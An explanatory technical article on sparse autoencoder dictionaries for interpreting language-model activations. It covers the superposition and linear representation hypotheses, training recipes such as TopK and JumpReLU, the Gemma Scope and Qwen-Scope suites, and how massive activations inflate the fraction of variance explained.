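# Sparse autoencoder dictionaries: how much of a neural network's activity they explain, and how to explain more

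## What is a dictionary of neural activations?

A dictionary of neural activations is a large set of directions, called atoms, learned from data so that their weighted sums approximate a neural network's internal states. A dictionary may hold thousands or millions of atoms, but only a few are used to approximate any one state. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, build dictionaries because single neurons are often hard to interpret and they hope single atoms will be easier. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns the atoms by reconstructing the larger network's states. The reconstruction always has some error. How large the error is, and whether it matters, depends on the dictionary's size and training and on how the error is measured.

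### Activations and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, many of the activations that researchers study come from the residual stream, a vector at each token position that passes from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a channel through which all the layers communicate. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers.

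The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, but far more neurons than that write to the stream. A transformer's neurons are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, by halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

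The individual numbers in an activation vector often have no single clear meaning. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect them to have one, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. MLP neurons are more likely to be meaningful, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which somewhat favours aligning concepts with individual neurons. Even so, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An older example is a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

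### Features as directions

The standard explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents features as directions in the space of activations. Features are properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic script". An activation is then a sum of a few feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus the vector for "man", plus the vector for "woman", is close to the vector for "queen". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the hypothesis its current popularity. It argued for the hypothesis partly on the engineering grounds that a layer starts with a linear map, so it can pick out a feature in one step if an earlier layer stored that feature as a direction. Features are harder to define. The paper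 tentatively defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concedes that this is slightly circular.

Superposition is the further claim that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When features use nearly perpendicular directions, they interfere with each other, because the activation along one feature's direction also includes a little of every other feature that is present and not exactly perpendicular to it. If each feature is rare, few are present at once, so the interference is usually small, and a nonlinear function can filter much of it out.

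Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them through a ReLU, a function that sets negative numbers to zero. When all the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

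The pentagon's geometry shows why this works and when it fails. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds 0.31 to each neighbour's reading, which a small negative offset can cancel. It adds −0.81 to each of the other two readings, which the ReLU removes. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at strength 1, they add 0.62 to its reading, and the absent feature begins to look present.

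### Doubts about both hypotheses

Neither idea is settled. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, several models place numbers along a spiral, and one kind of recurrent network encodes token position in concentric shells. The weak version is so hard to refute that Lee and colleagues question whether it should be called a hypothesis.

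Whether a network's code appears linear also depends on which features one looks for. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers for telling black stones from white ones were right only 62 to 75% of the time, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. Linear classifiers for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. That result supports the hypothesis for Othello, but it also shows how much freedom a defender of the hypothesis has to try different features when the first ones fail.

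Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a set of perpendicular features, rotated away from the neuron axes, produces the same mixed responses. Polysemantic neurons also appear in models with spare capacity, and nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Bricken and colleagues, who think superposition is common, found another cause. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with a calculation for a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic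 neuron. More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found MLP neurons to be as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, which is a reason to reconsider interpreting neurons directly.

A dictionary can still work despite most of this, because it needs many, but not all, features to be roughly linear and rarely present.

### The sparse linear model

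The model behind every dictionary is one line:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

Here x is an activation, b is a fixed offset, dᵢ is the i-th atom (a direction of length one), and zᵢ is a coefficient giving that atom's strength on this input. "Sparse" means that most of the zᵢ are zero. The dictionary is "overcomplete" if it has more atoms than x has entries.

An overcomplete dictionary would be useless for interpretation without sparsity. Writing a 512-entry activation as a combination of 4,096 atoms gives 512 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which in general have infinitely many exact solutions. Requiring nearly all coefficients to be zero can narrow these to one. The same problem arises in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has entries. Finding the sparsest solution is NP-hard, so all practical methods approximate it.

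The researcher chooses the number of atoms before training, so it is not an estimate of how many features the network has. Shi and colleagues stress that a dictionary with 30 million atoms does not establish that the network has 30 million features, since many atoms probably overlap.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is an older and more familiar way to decompose a set of vectors. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation perpendicular to that one, and so on. It returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so with five features in two dimensions, at least three features don't get a direction of their own. Practically every input has a nonzero coefficient on all of the directions. For a given number of directions, all used on every input, no other choice reconstructs the activations with a smaller squared error,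 and including every component brings the error to zero. A dictionary is meant to reconstruct each activation from only a few atoms, which is harder, in the hope that those few correspond to what the network represents.

### From image patches to language models

The method is older than its use on neural networks. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field tried to explain why cells in the visual cortex respond to short edges at particular positions and angles. They modelled 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs as sums of 192 learned patterns, with a penalty on spreading activity over many coefficients. The learned patterns were small oriented edges, much like the cells' preferred stimuli, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance. Principal components of the same kind of data looked nothing like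 cortical cells. The algorithm also allowed for more patterns than the 256 pixels in a patch, and Olshausen and Field studied this overcomplete case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997). Engineers then wanted faster ways to fit dictionaries. In *K-SVD* (2006), Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein alternated between finding sparse coefficients for the current atoms and updating the atoms and their coefficients to fit the data better. They presented this as a generalisation of k-means clustering, the extreme case where each example uses one atom with a coefficient of exactly one.

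Researchers soon moved from toy models of superposition to language models. In December 2022, *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, described a test on artificial activations built from twice as many known features as there were dimensions. A very simple autoencoder recovered the features almost completely. Conjecture's first try on a small language model gave results too different from the artificial ones to interpret. In September 2023, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained dictionaries on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. To score an atom, they had a language model describe the text that activated it, then use that description to predict the atom's activity on other text. Atoms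 scored better on average than single stream dimensions, random directions or principal components, although the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

### Anthropic's one-layer study

A month later, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published the study that did most to make the method concrete. They used a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that nobody knew how to interpret. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion samples of the MLP's activations, and closely examined a dictionary of 4,096 atoms. They had tried classical dictionary learning but switched to autoencoders, partly because autoencoders handle billions of examples more easily, and partly because a more powerful solver might extract features that the network's own simple layers could not access.

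One atom responded mainly to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text, but 81% of the tokens on which the atom was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the atom's coefficient to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron responded to Arabic this specifically. The neuron whose activity correlated best with the atom's responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, yielded an atom whose activity correlated with the first atom's at 0.91, so the finding was not an accident of one training run. Bricken and colleagues say that they picked such cases because they were easy to check, and most atoms are harder to interpret. Later work used much larger models and dictionaries, and Shi and colleagues list dictionaries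 of 16 million and 34 million atoms.

### Two senses of coverage

How much of a network's activity a dictionary explains can mean either variance coverage or concept coverage. Variance coverage is the share of the activations' variation around their mean that the dictionary reconstructs. Concept coverage is the share of features on a chosen list that have a matching atom. The two can differ greatly for the same dictionary.

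For example, suppose that every activation on Arabic text contains an extra component for the script, unrelated to the rest of the activation and as long as a typical activation's distance from the mean. This feature would be very prominent, but it is present on only 0.13% of tokens, so it would account for only about 0.13% of the variance. A dictionary with no atom for Arabic script would still explain about 99.87% of the variance if it reconstructed everything else perfectly. If a dictionary explains 90% of the variance, the 10% it misses could include about 75 concepts of this kind.

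Conjecture also found high variance coverage with poor concept coverage in artificial data. When the penalty on active atoms was too weak, the autoencoder rebuilt the activations well but got the underlying features wrong. The researchers could see this only because they had made the features themselves. They averaged the similarity between each true feature and the atom closest to it in direction.

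A trained language model comes with no such answer key, so someone has to supply the list of features and decide what counts as a match. For example, the Arabic atom correlates at 0.74 with a rule-based detector of Arabic characters. But in a handful of random examples, it was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic atom was active there instead. Whether that dictionary has several atoms for Arabic script or possibly none depends on how strict the standard for a match is.

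## How is a sparse autoencoder trained?

Researchers collect a large sample of activations from one place in a trained network, whose weights stay frozen. They then adjust the autoencoder's weights, a few thousand activations at a time, so that a few active atoms reconstruct each activation with a small squared error. This procedure optimizes for variance coverage, but it uses no list of features, so concept coverage is at best a by-product.

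### Collecting the activations

The first step is to run text through the network and save the activation at one layer for every token position. Each saved activation is one training example, with no label for its token or document. The text has to resemble what the network normally processes. For example, no atom for Arabic script can form if the text contains no Arabic. In *Gemma Scope*, a widely reused public suite of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used the kind of text on which Google had trained the first Gemma models. They saved activations from three sites in a layer: the attention heads' outputs, the MLP's output and the residual stream after the MLP.

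Activations take up far more space than text. Eight billion of them from one site in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 fill about 100 tebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes in total because they wanted to train many dictionaries on the same activations with different settings. They estimate that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. Smaller projects can generate activations during training and hold only a buffer in memory, as Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues did in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024).

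Lieberum and colleagues discard the activations at special tokens, which mark the start and end of a text or pad out short texts. Padding has no content to explain, and the activation at the first position in a sequence can be enormously long. Squared error grows with the square of length, so an activation 100 times longer than usual can add 10,000 times as much to the loss, and training would prioritize reconstructing it over everything else. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a suite for Alibaba's Qwen models, the Qwen Team filtered out all extremely long activations, whatever the token. These were most common in two of the seven models, especially at the first token. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the Qwen Team did not specify the length cutoff, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which activations the training left out.

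The next step is to shuffle the activations, because those from the same passage are highly correlated. Without shuffling, a batch of 4,096 activations from 2,048-token passages would cover just two passages, and the update would pull the atoms towards the topics of those two. The usual remedy is to fill a buffer with about a million activations, shuffle it and draw batches from it. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues found that shuffling mattered for Pythia-2.8B with 2,048-token passages, although earlier work on a one-layer model with 128-token passages had suggested otherwise. Passage length is a plausible reason for the difference, since 4,096 activations from 128-token passages cover 32 passages even without shuffling. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that shuffling the whole dataset perfectly would add little, but they did not test this systematically.

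The activations are rescaled last, because their typical length differs by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. If activations are 10 times longer, the squared error is 100 times larger, but a penalty on the number of active atoms stays the same, so a penalty weight that suits one layer could be far too weak at another. Lieberum and colleagues divide all activations from a site by one fixed number, chosen so that their mean squared length is 1. After training, they fold this number into the autoencoder's weights so that the autoencoder can take raw activations.

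Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead subtracted from each activation the mean of its own entries and scaled the result to length 1, as described in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. This makes every token count about equally in the loss, whereas a fixed divisor lets long activations count for more, but the autoencoder no longer has to reproduce differences in length. Errors measured on data scaled in these two ways are not directly comparable.

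### Encoder, gate and decoder

For an activation x with n entries and a dictionary of m atoms, the autoencoder computes three things in turn:

a = W_enc (x − b) + b_enc

z = gate(a)

x̂ = b + W_dec z

The encoder matrix W_enc has m rows, one for each atom, and b_enc is a list of m offsets. Each entry of a, called a pre-activation, is a first estimate of how strongly one atom is present. The gate sets most of these estimates to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the atoms, so the last line is the sparse linear model b + Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ again. Qwen3-8B's residual stream has 4,096 entries, so for a dictionary of 65,536 atoms the two matrices have about 537 million weights in total.

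The encoder makes one linear pass and then applies the gate, without searching, so it does not generally find the best few atoms.

Four gates are common. The oldest of them in this line of work, which Bricken and colleagues used, is a ReLU with an L1 penalty. The coefficient is zᵢ = max(0, aᵢ), and the loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the coefficients times a weight λ that the researcher chooses. A ReLU alone would leave many atoms weakly active, and the penalty pushes their coefficients to zero. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active atoms, or L0, but that number changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. They use the sum of the coefficients instead because it does have a slope. But λ controls the number of active atoms only indirectly,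 so researchers have to try several values to get the number they want.

The TopK gate, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The loss needs no sparsity penalty because the gate fixes the number of active atoms. That number is the same for every input, whether it is a rare technical term or a comma.

Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number of active atoms vary between inputs, so that k is only an average. For a batch of N inputs, BatchTopK keeps the N × k largest pre-activations in the whole batch. Suppose k is 1 and the batch has two inputs, with pre-activations of 1.8, 2.6 and 3.2 on the first and 0.5, 0 and 0.3 on the second. BatchTopK keeps 3.2 and 2.6, so the first input gets two atoms and the second gets none. In one of their trained dictionaries, some inputs used a single atom and others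 more than 80. If this rule were kept after training, the atoms active on one input would depend on the other inputs in the batch. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace it with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest coefficient kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

JumpReLU has thresholds during training too, a separate one for each atom. If aᵢ is above the threshold θᵢ, then zᵢ = aᵢ, and otherwise zᵢ = 0. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained it with a penalty on the count itself:

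‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active atoms)

They illustrate the threshold's purpose with an atom whose pre-activation is often slightly above zero even when its feature is absent. If these false readings go up to 0.3 and the atom reads 2 when the feature is present, a plain ReLU lets the false readings through. Lowering the offset by 0.3 removes them but also reduces the true reading to 1.7. A threshold of 0.3 removes them and leaves the true reading at 2.

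Ordinary gradients can't train the thresholds, because a slight change in θᵢ doesn't affect the loss on a single input unless a pre-activation crosses the threshold, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. The average loss over all inputs does change smoothly. A small rise in the threshold switches the atom off for the few inputs that were just above it, and for each of them the squared error rises and the sparsity penalty falls by λ. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues derived the slope of the average loss from these two changes and estimate it from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow, because few inputs land in it, and biased if the window is too wide. They implement it as a straight-through estimator, a substitute derivative used only when the program computes gradients.

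### An example by hand

Suppose a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations with two entries from a dictionary of three atoms, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It has no biases, and each encoder row equals the corresponding atom. For the input (1.8, 2.6), the pre-activations are 1.8, 2.6 and 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 2.6 = 3.16. A TopK gate with k = 1 keeps only the largest, 3.16. The reconstruction is 3.16 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.896, 2.528), and the squared error is 0.096² + 0.072² = 0.0144. The squared length of the input is 10, so the error is 0.144% of that. The squared error would have been 6.76 with only the first atom and 3.24 with only the second.

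A second active atom could remove the remaining error, since 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.2 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 2.6). But with k = 2, this encoder would keep coefficients of 3.16 and 2.6 instead of 3 and 0.2. It would count most of the input's second entry twice and reconstruct (1.896, 5.128), raising the squared error to 6.4.

The encoder can use overlapping atoms together only if its rows differ from the atoms. Rows of (1, −0.75), (−1.33, 1) and (1.67, 0) would give pre-activations of about −0.15, 0.2 and 3, which match the exact solution once the negative value is set to zero. The same rows do badly on the input (1, 0), because they activate the third atom at 1.67 although the first atom alone would be enough. Training can only optimize how well the rows work on average. Lieberum and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, start the encoder as a copy of the atoms and then let the two diverge during training.

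### Why the L1 penalty shrinks coefficients

The same example shows what an L1 penalty costs. Suppose that only the third atom is active and that its coefficient z is free to vary. The squared error is 0.0144 + (3.16 − z)², because the part that the atom cannot reach is perpendicular to it. Adding λz and setting the slope to zero gives

z = 3.16 − λ/2

With λ = 1, the coefficient falls to 2.66 and the squared error rises to 0.2644, about 18 times what it was. The same single atom is active, so accuracy has dropped without any gain in sparsity.

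For atoms that do not overlap, the L1 penalty subtracts λ/2 from every coefficient, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. At λ = 1, a feature of strength 1 is reduced to 0.5, and a feature of strength 0.5 disappears. If the penalty is instead on the number of active atoms, activating an isolated atom at strength s reduces the squared error by s² and adds λ to the penalty. The best solution therefore leaves coefficients above √λ unchanged and sets smaller ones to zero. At λ = 1, this keeps a feature of strength 3.16 in full but drops one of strength 0.9, which the L1 penalty would have kept at 0.4.

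Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained dictionaries by dividing the average squared length of the reconstructions by their average dot product with the original activations. This ratio equals 1 if no overall rescaling would reduce the error, and it falls below 1 if the reconstructions are too short. In the example it is 2.66/3.16, or 0.84. For ReLU dictionaries on a one-layer model it was below 1, and it fell further as λ increased. Scaling the coefficients back up afterwards recovers only part of the loss, because the penalty also affects which directions the autoencoder learns. The researchers proposed a gated autoencoder, in which one part of the encoder decides which atoms are active, another estimates their strength, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first. If the two parts share weights as the paper recommends, this is equivalent to a JumpReLU gate.

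### Updating and renormalising

After computing the loss on a batch, the training program calculates how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. In the one-atom example without a penalty, a plain gradient step of size 0.01 turns the third atom from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.594, 0.805), closer to the direction of the input. If the encoder row turns with it, the squared error falls from 0.0144 to 0.0092. In practice, each step averages over thousands of activations, so an atom's direction comes to fit many inputs. Most recipes use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, and some add a loss term to revive dead atoms.

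The program then rescales every atom to length 1. Otherwise, training could lower an L1 penalty without making fewer atoms active. Doubling the length of every atom and halving every coefficient halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the active atoms unchanged, and this can be repeated indefinitely. One alternative, which *Jumping Ahead* credits to Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, multiplies each coefficient in the penalty by the length of its atom, so the lengths can vary without this rescaling changing the penalty. A penalty on the number of active atoms doesn't have this problem, but Lieberum and colleagues keep atoms at length 1 anyway. Before each step, they also remove the part of the gradient that would only change an atom's length.

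### The Gemma Scope recipe

Gemma Scope's main release has over 2,000 JumpReLU autoencoders. They cover more than 400 combinations of site, layer and dictionary size, with versions that differ in their number of active atoms. Lieberum and colleagues trained them on batches of 4,096 activations, raising the learning rate to 0.00007 over the first 1,000 updates and the penalty weight λ from zero to its full value over the first 10,000.

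Dictionaries of about 16,400 atoms were trained on 4 billion tokens, in nearly a million updates. Dictionaries of about one million atoms were trained on 16 billion tokens, and all the others on 8 billion. The amount of data grew much more slowly than the size of the dictionaries. If 100 atoms are active on each token, the average atom is active on about 24 million training tokens in the small dictionary and 1.5 million in the large one. For a dictionary of 131,000 atoms, each update took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so training on 8 billion tokens would take about a day. The whole project used over a fifth as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

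Other teams have chosen different token counts. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens to train a dictionary of 16 million atoms on GPT-4. Bricken and colleagues had earlier settled on 8 billion activations for a far smaller model because more data seemed to make the atoms sharper and easier to interpret. But *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries trained on 5 million activations came close to those trained on 500 million, measured by how well a model predicts text from the reconstructions.

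### What newer suites changed

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, extended the suite to Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They kept the JumpReLU gate, the shuffling, the rescaling, the batch size and the learning rate, and mostly changed the loss. The sparsity term grows with the square of the difference between the number of active atoms and a target, so it penalizes having too few as well as too many. Researchers can therefore set a target of 10, 50 or 150 active atoms without searching for the right λ. The permitted penalty also phases in over 50,000 updates instead of 10,000.

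McDougall and colleagues added a second new penalty, on atoms that are active too often. *Jumping Ahead* had found that both JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries contain a few atoms active on more than 10% of tokens, which tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 atoms. A strong version of the new penalty eliminated such atoms from McDougall and colleagues' dictionaries. They also used a Matryoshka loss, which requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. For a few dictionaries, they added a short final stage in which the loss also measures how much the language model's predictions change when reconstructions replace its activations.

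For chat models, McDougall and colleagues started from the finished dictionary for the corresponding base model, the version before chat training, and continued training it on the chat model's responses to real users' prompts. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had suggested that most atoms carry over from the base model to the chat model.

The 2026 suites use different training recipes. The Qwen Team returned to TopK, with k set to 50 or 100, and trained dictionaries of 32,000 to 128,000 atoms on the residual stream at every layer of seven models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept JumpReLU and a target number of active atoms, but used batches of 20,480 and phased in the penalty over only 2,000 updates. Its dictionaries are for chat versions of Qwen3 but were trained only on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational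 web pages. Because the suites differ in language model, training text and several settings at once, we can't tell which of these caused a difference in variance coverage between two suites.

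## What does the fraction of variance explained measure?

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) compares a dictionary's squared error with that of a baseline that predicts the mean activation for every input. Two suites of dictionaries can report different figures because their training recipes differ, but also because researchers divide by different quantities, rescale the activations differently and count different tokens. These measurement choices can change the FVE of the same dictionary by 20 percentage points or more.

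Let x be an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the mean activation. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the FVE are

FVU = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

FVE = 1 − FVU

Both sums run over every activation in the evaluation sample. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the mean. The FVE can be negative, because a bad reconstruction can be further from the activation than the mean is. Some papers report the FVU as a normalised mean squared error. Gao and colleagues, for example, divide their squared error by the error of always predicting the mean.

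Both sums use squared distances, so extremely long activation vectors contribute heavily to them. Directions along which activations vary widely also contribute heavily, whatever the network uses them for.

### How conventions change the figure

One variation divides by the raw squared length, Σ‖x‖², instead of the squared distance from the mean. On average, the raw squared length exceeds the variance by ‖x̄‖², so the two versions agree only if the mean is close to zero. Suppose the activations are (10, 1), (10, −1), (10, 2) and (10, −2), whose mean is (10, 0). A dictionary with no active atoms that always outputs its offset b = (10, 0) has a total squared error of 10. The squared distances from the mean also add up to 10, so the FVE is 0. The raw squared lengths add up to 410, so the other version gives 1 − 10/410, or 97.6%.

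The fraction can also be computed in two ways, either as one ratio over all inputs, as in the formula above, or as the average of a separate ratio for each input. Suppose a sample has 99 ordinary activations at a squared distance of 1 from the mean and one extreme activation at a squared distance of 901. Dictionary A has a squared error of 0.5 on every activation. Dictionary B has a squared error of 0.1 on each ordinary activation and 90.1 on the extreme one. The single ratio is 95% for A and 90% for B, while the average ratio is about 50% for A and 90% for B.

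| Convention | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| One ratio over all inputs | 95% | 90% |
| Average of the ratios for each input | 50.5% | 90% |
| One ratio, without the extreme activation | 45% | 89% |

Dictionary A wins under the first convention and loses badly under the other two, although it reconstructs 99 of the 100 inputs worse.

Real activations behave much like this example. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan evaluated a public dictionary for Pythia-160M on Wikipedia text cut into passages of different lengths. With 128-token passages, the dictionary explained 97.6% of the variance, or 96.0% when they left out the first token of each passage. With 2,049-token passages, where first tokens are a much smaller share of the text, it explained 88.1%.

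The effect was larger for the Qwen-Scope dictionaries. At layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, one dictionary explained 93% of the variance over all tokens, but only 72% once Delisle and Tan dropped the longest 0.8% of activations. At layer 7, dropping a similar share raised the variance explained from −2% to 76%. The Qwen Team had left extremely long activations out of training, so the layer 7 dictionary had not learned to reconstruct them.

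Rescaling the activations first also changes which errors count, so two valid measurements can rank the same dictionaries differently. Scaling each activation to length 1, as Gao and colleagues do, makes tokens count more equally, while other transformations stretch some directions more than others. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, studied the scaling applied by the readout, the final linear map that turns an activation into a score for each possible output. If the readout multiplies one direction by 100 and another by 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error of the scores as an equal error along the second. They trained dictionaries on three language models, some with the readout's scaling and some without. The dictionaries trained without it explained more variance in the unscaled activations in all 18 settings,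 but those trained with it did better on the output scores in 17 of the 18.

### Massive activations

First tokens matter so much because many language models produce a few enormous numbers there. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named these numbers massive activations. Each is a single entry of the activation vector, and some are 100,000 times larger than other entries. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two fixed entries of the residual stream, at the starting token and at the first full stop or line break.

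Massive activations have nearly the same values whatever the text, so they carry little information about it, but the model needs them. They cause attention heads, the components that copy information between token positions, to put much of their weight on the few tokens where these activations occur. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) explains that the heads then copy nearly the same information for every token, which in effect adds a constant to their output.

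A rare component can dominate the variance if it is long enough. Suppose 1% of activations contain an extra component along one fixed direction, 100 times as long as an ordinary activation's typical distance from the mean. If the ordinary variance is 1, this component adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99. That is 99% of the total variance, so principal component analysis will return its direction as the first principal component (PC1).

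Delisle and Tan found 70 to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component (PC1) in the middle layers of the models they studied. In Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 10% after the first layer, 59% after the third, 93% after the fourth and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies, it stayed at about 4 to 5% throughout, so the network learns PC1's dominance during training.

### Separating the dominant direction from the rest

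Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries on ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. Each dictionary had four times as many atoms as the residual stream has dimensions, with 64 active atoms per input. The training data were 5 million middle-layer activations from Wikipedia passages of at most 128 tokens. For most models, they repeated the training from several random starts. They measured the error along PC1 separately from the error in all other directions, and they call the latter content error.

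The two errors combine by a simple formula. Every error vector x − x̂ is the sum of a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it, so by Pythagoras the squared lengths of the parts add up to the squared length of the whole. Let V be the total variance and w₁ the share of it along PC1. The variance along PC1 is then w₁V, and the variance in the other directions is (1 − w₁)V. By the definition of FVU, the squared error along PC1 is FVU_PC1 × w₁V, and the squared error elsewhere is FVU_content × (1 − w₁)V. Adding these and dividing by V gives

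FVU_total = w₁ · FVU_PC1 + (1 − w₁) · FVU_content

The dictionaries reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly. Error along it made up less than 0.3% of the total error, so the first term is negligible and the total error is roughly the content error multiplied by (1 − w₁). For GPT-2, w₁ is about 0.97 and the content error is 0.14, so the total error is about 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042. The dictionary therefore explains about 99.6% of the variance, even though it misses 14% of the variance outside PC1.

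In the most extreme case, Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). The fraction missed outside PC1 was about 890 times the fraction missed overall.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total variance explained | Variance outside PC1 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
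| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.3% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Judged by total variance, the Qwen dictionaries are the best in the table. Judged by the variance outside PC1, they are the worst.

It is fair to object that PC1 is part of the network's activity too, so a dictionary deserves some credit for reconstructing it. The network certainly depends on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component with its average, Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 2.6 to 8.4. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, however, using a separate average for each token position left the loss almost unchanged. About 97% of the variance in those two models can therefore be replaced by one number per position, and nobody needs a dictionary for that. (In Qwen-2.5-7B, the same replacement still raised the loss to 4.4.)

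PCA provides a standard of comparison for the content error. With 64 components besides PC1, PCA missed 54% of GPT-2's variance outside PC1. It still missed 36% when Delisle and Tan picked the 64 most useful components separately for each token. Missing 14% is good by comparison, though the 99.6% figure is quite misleading.

Leaving out the first token is an easy remedy, but it works only for some models. PC1's share of the variance fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

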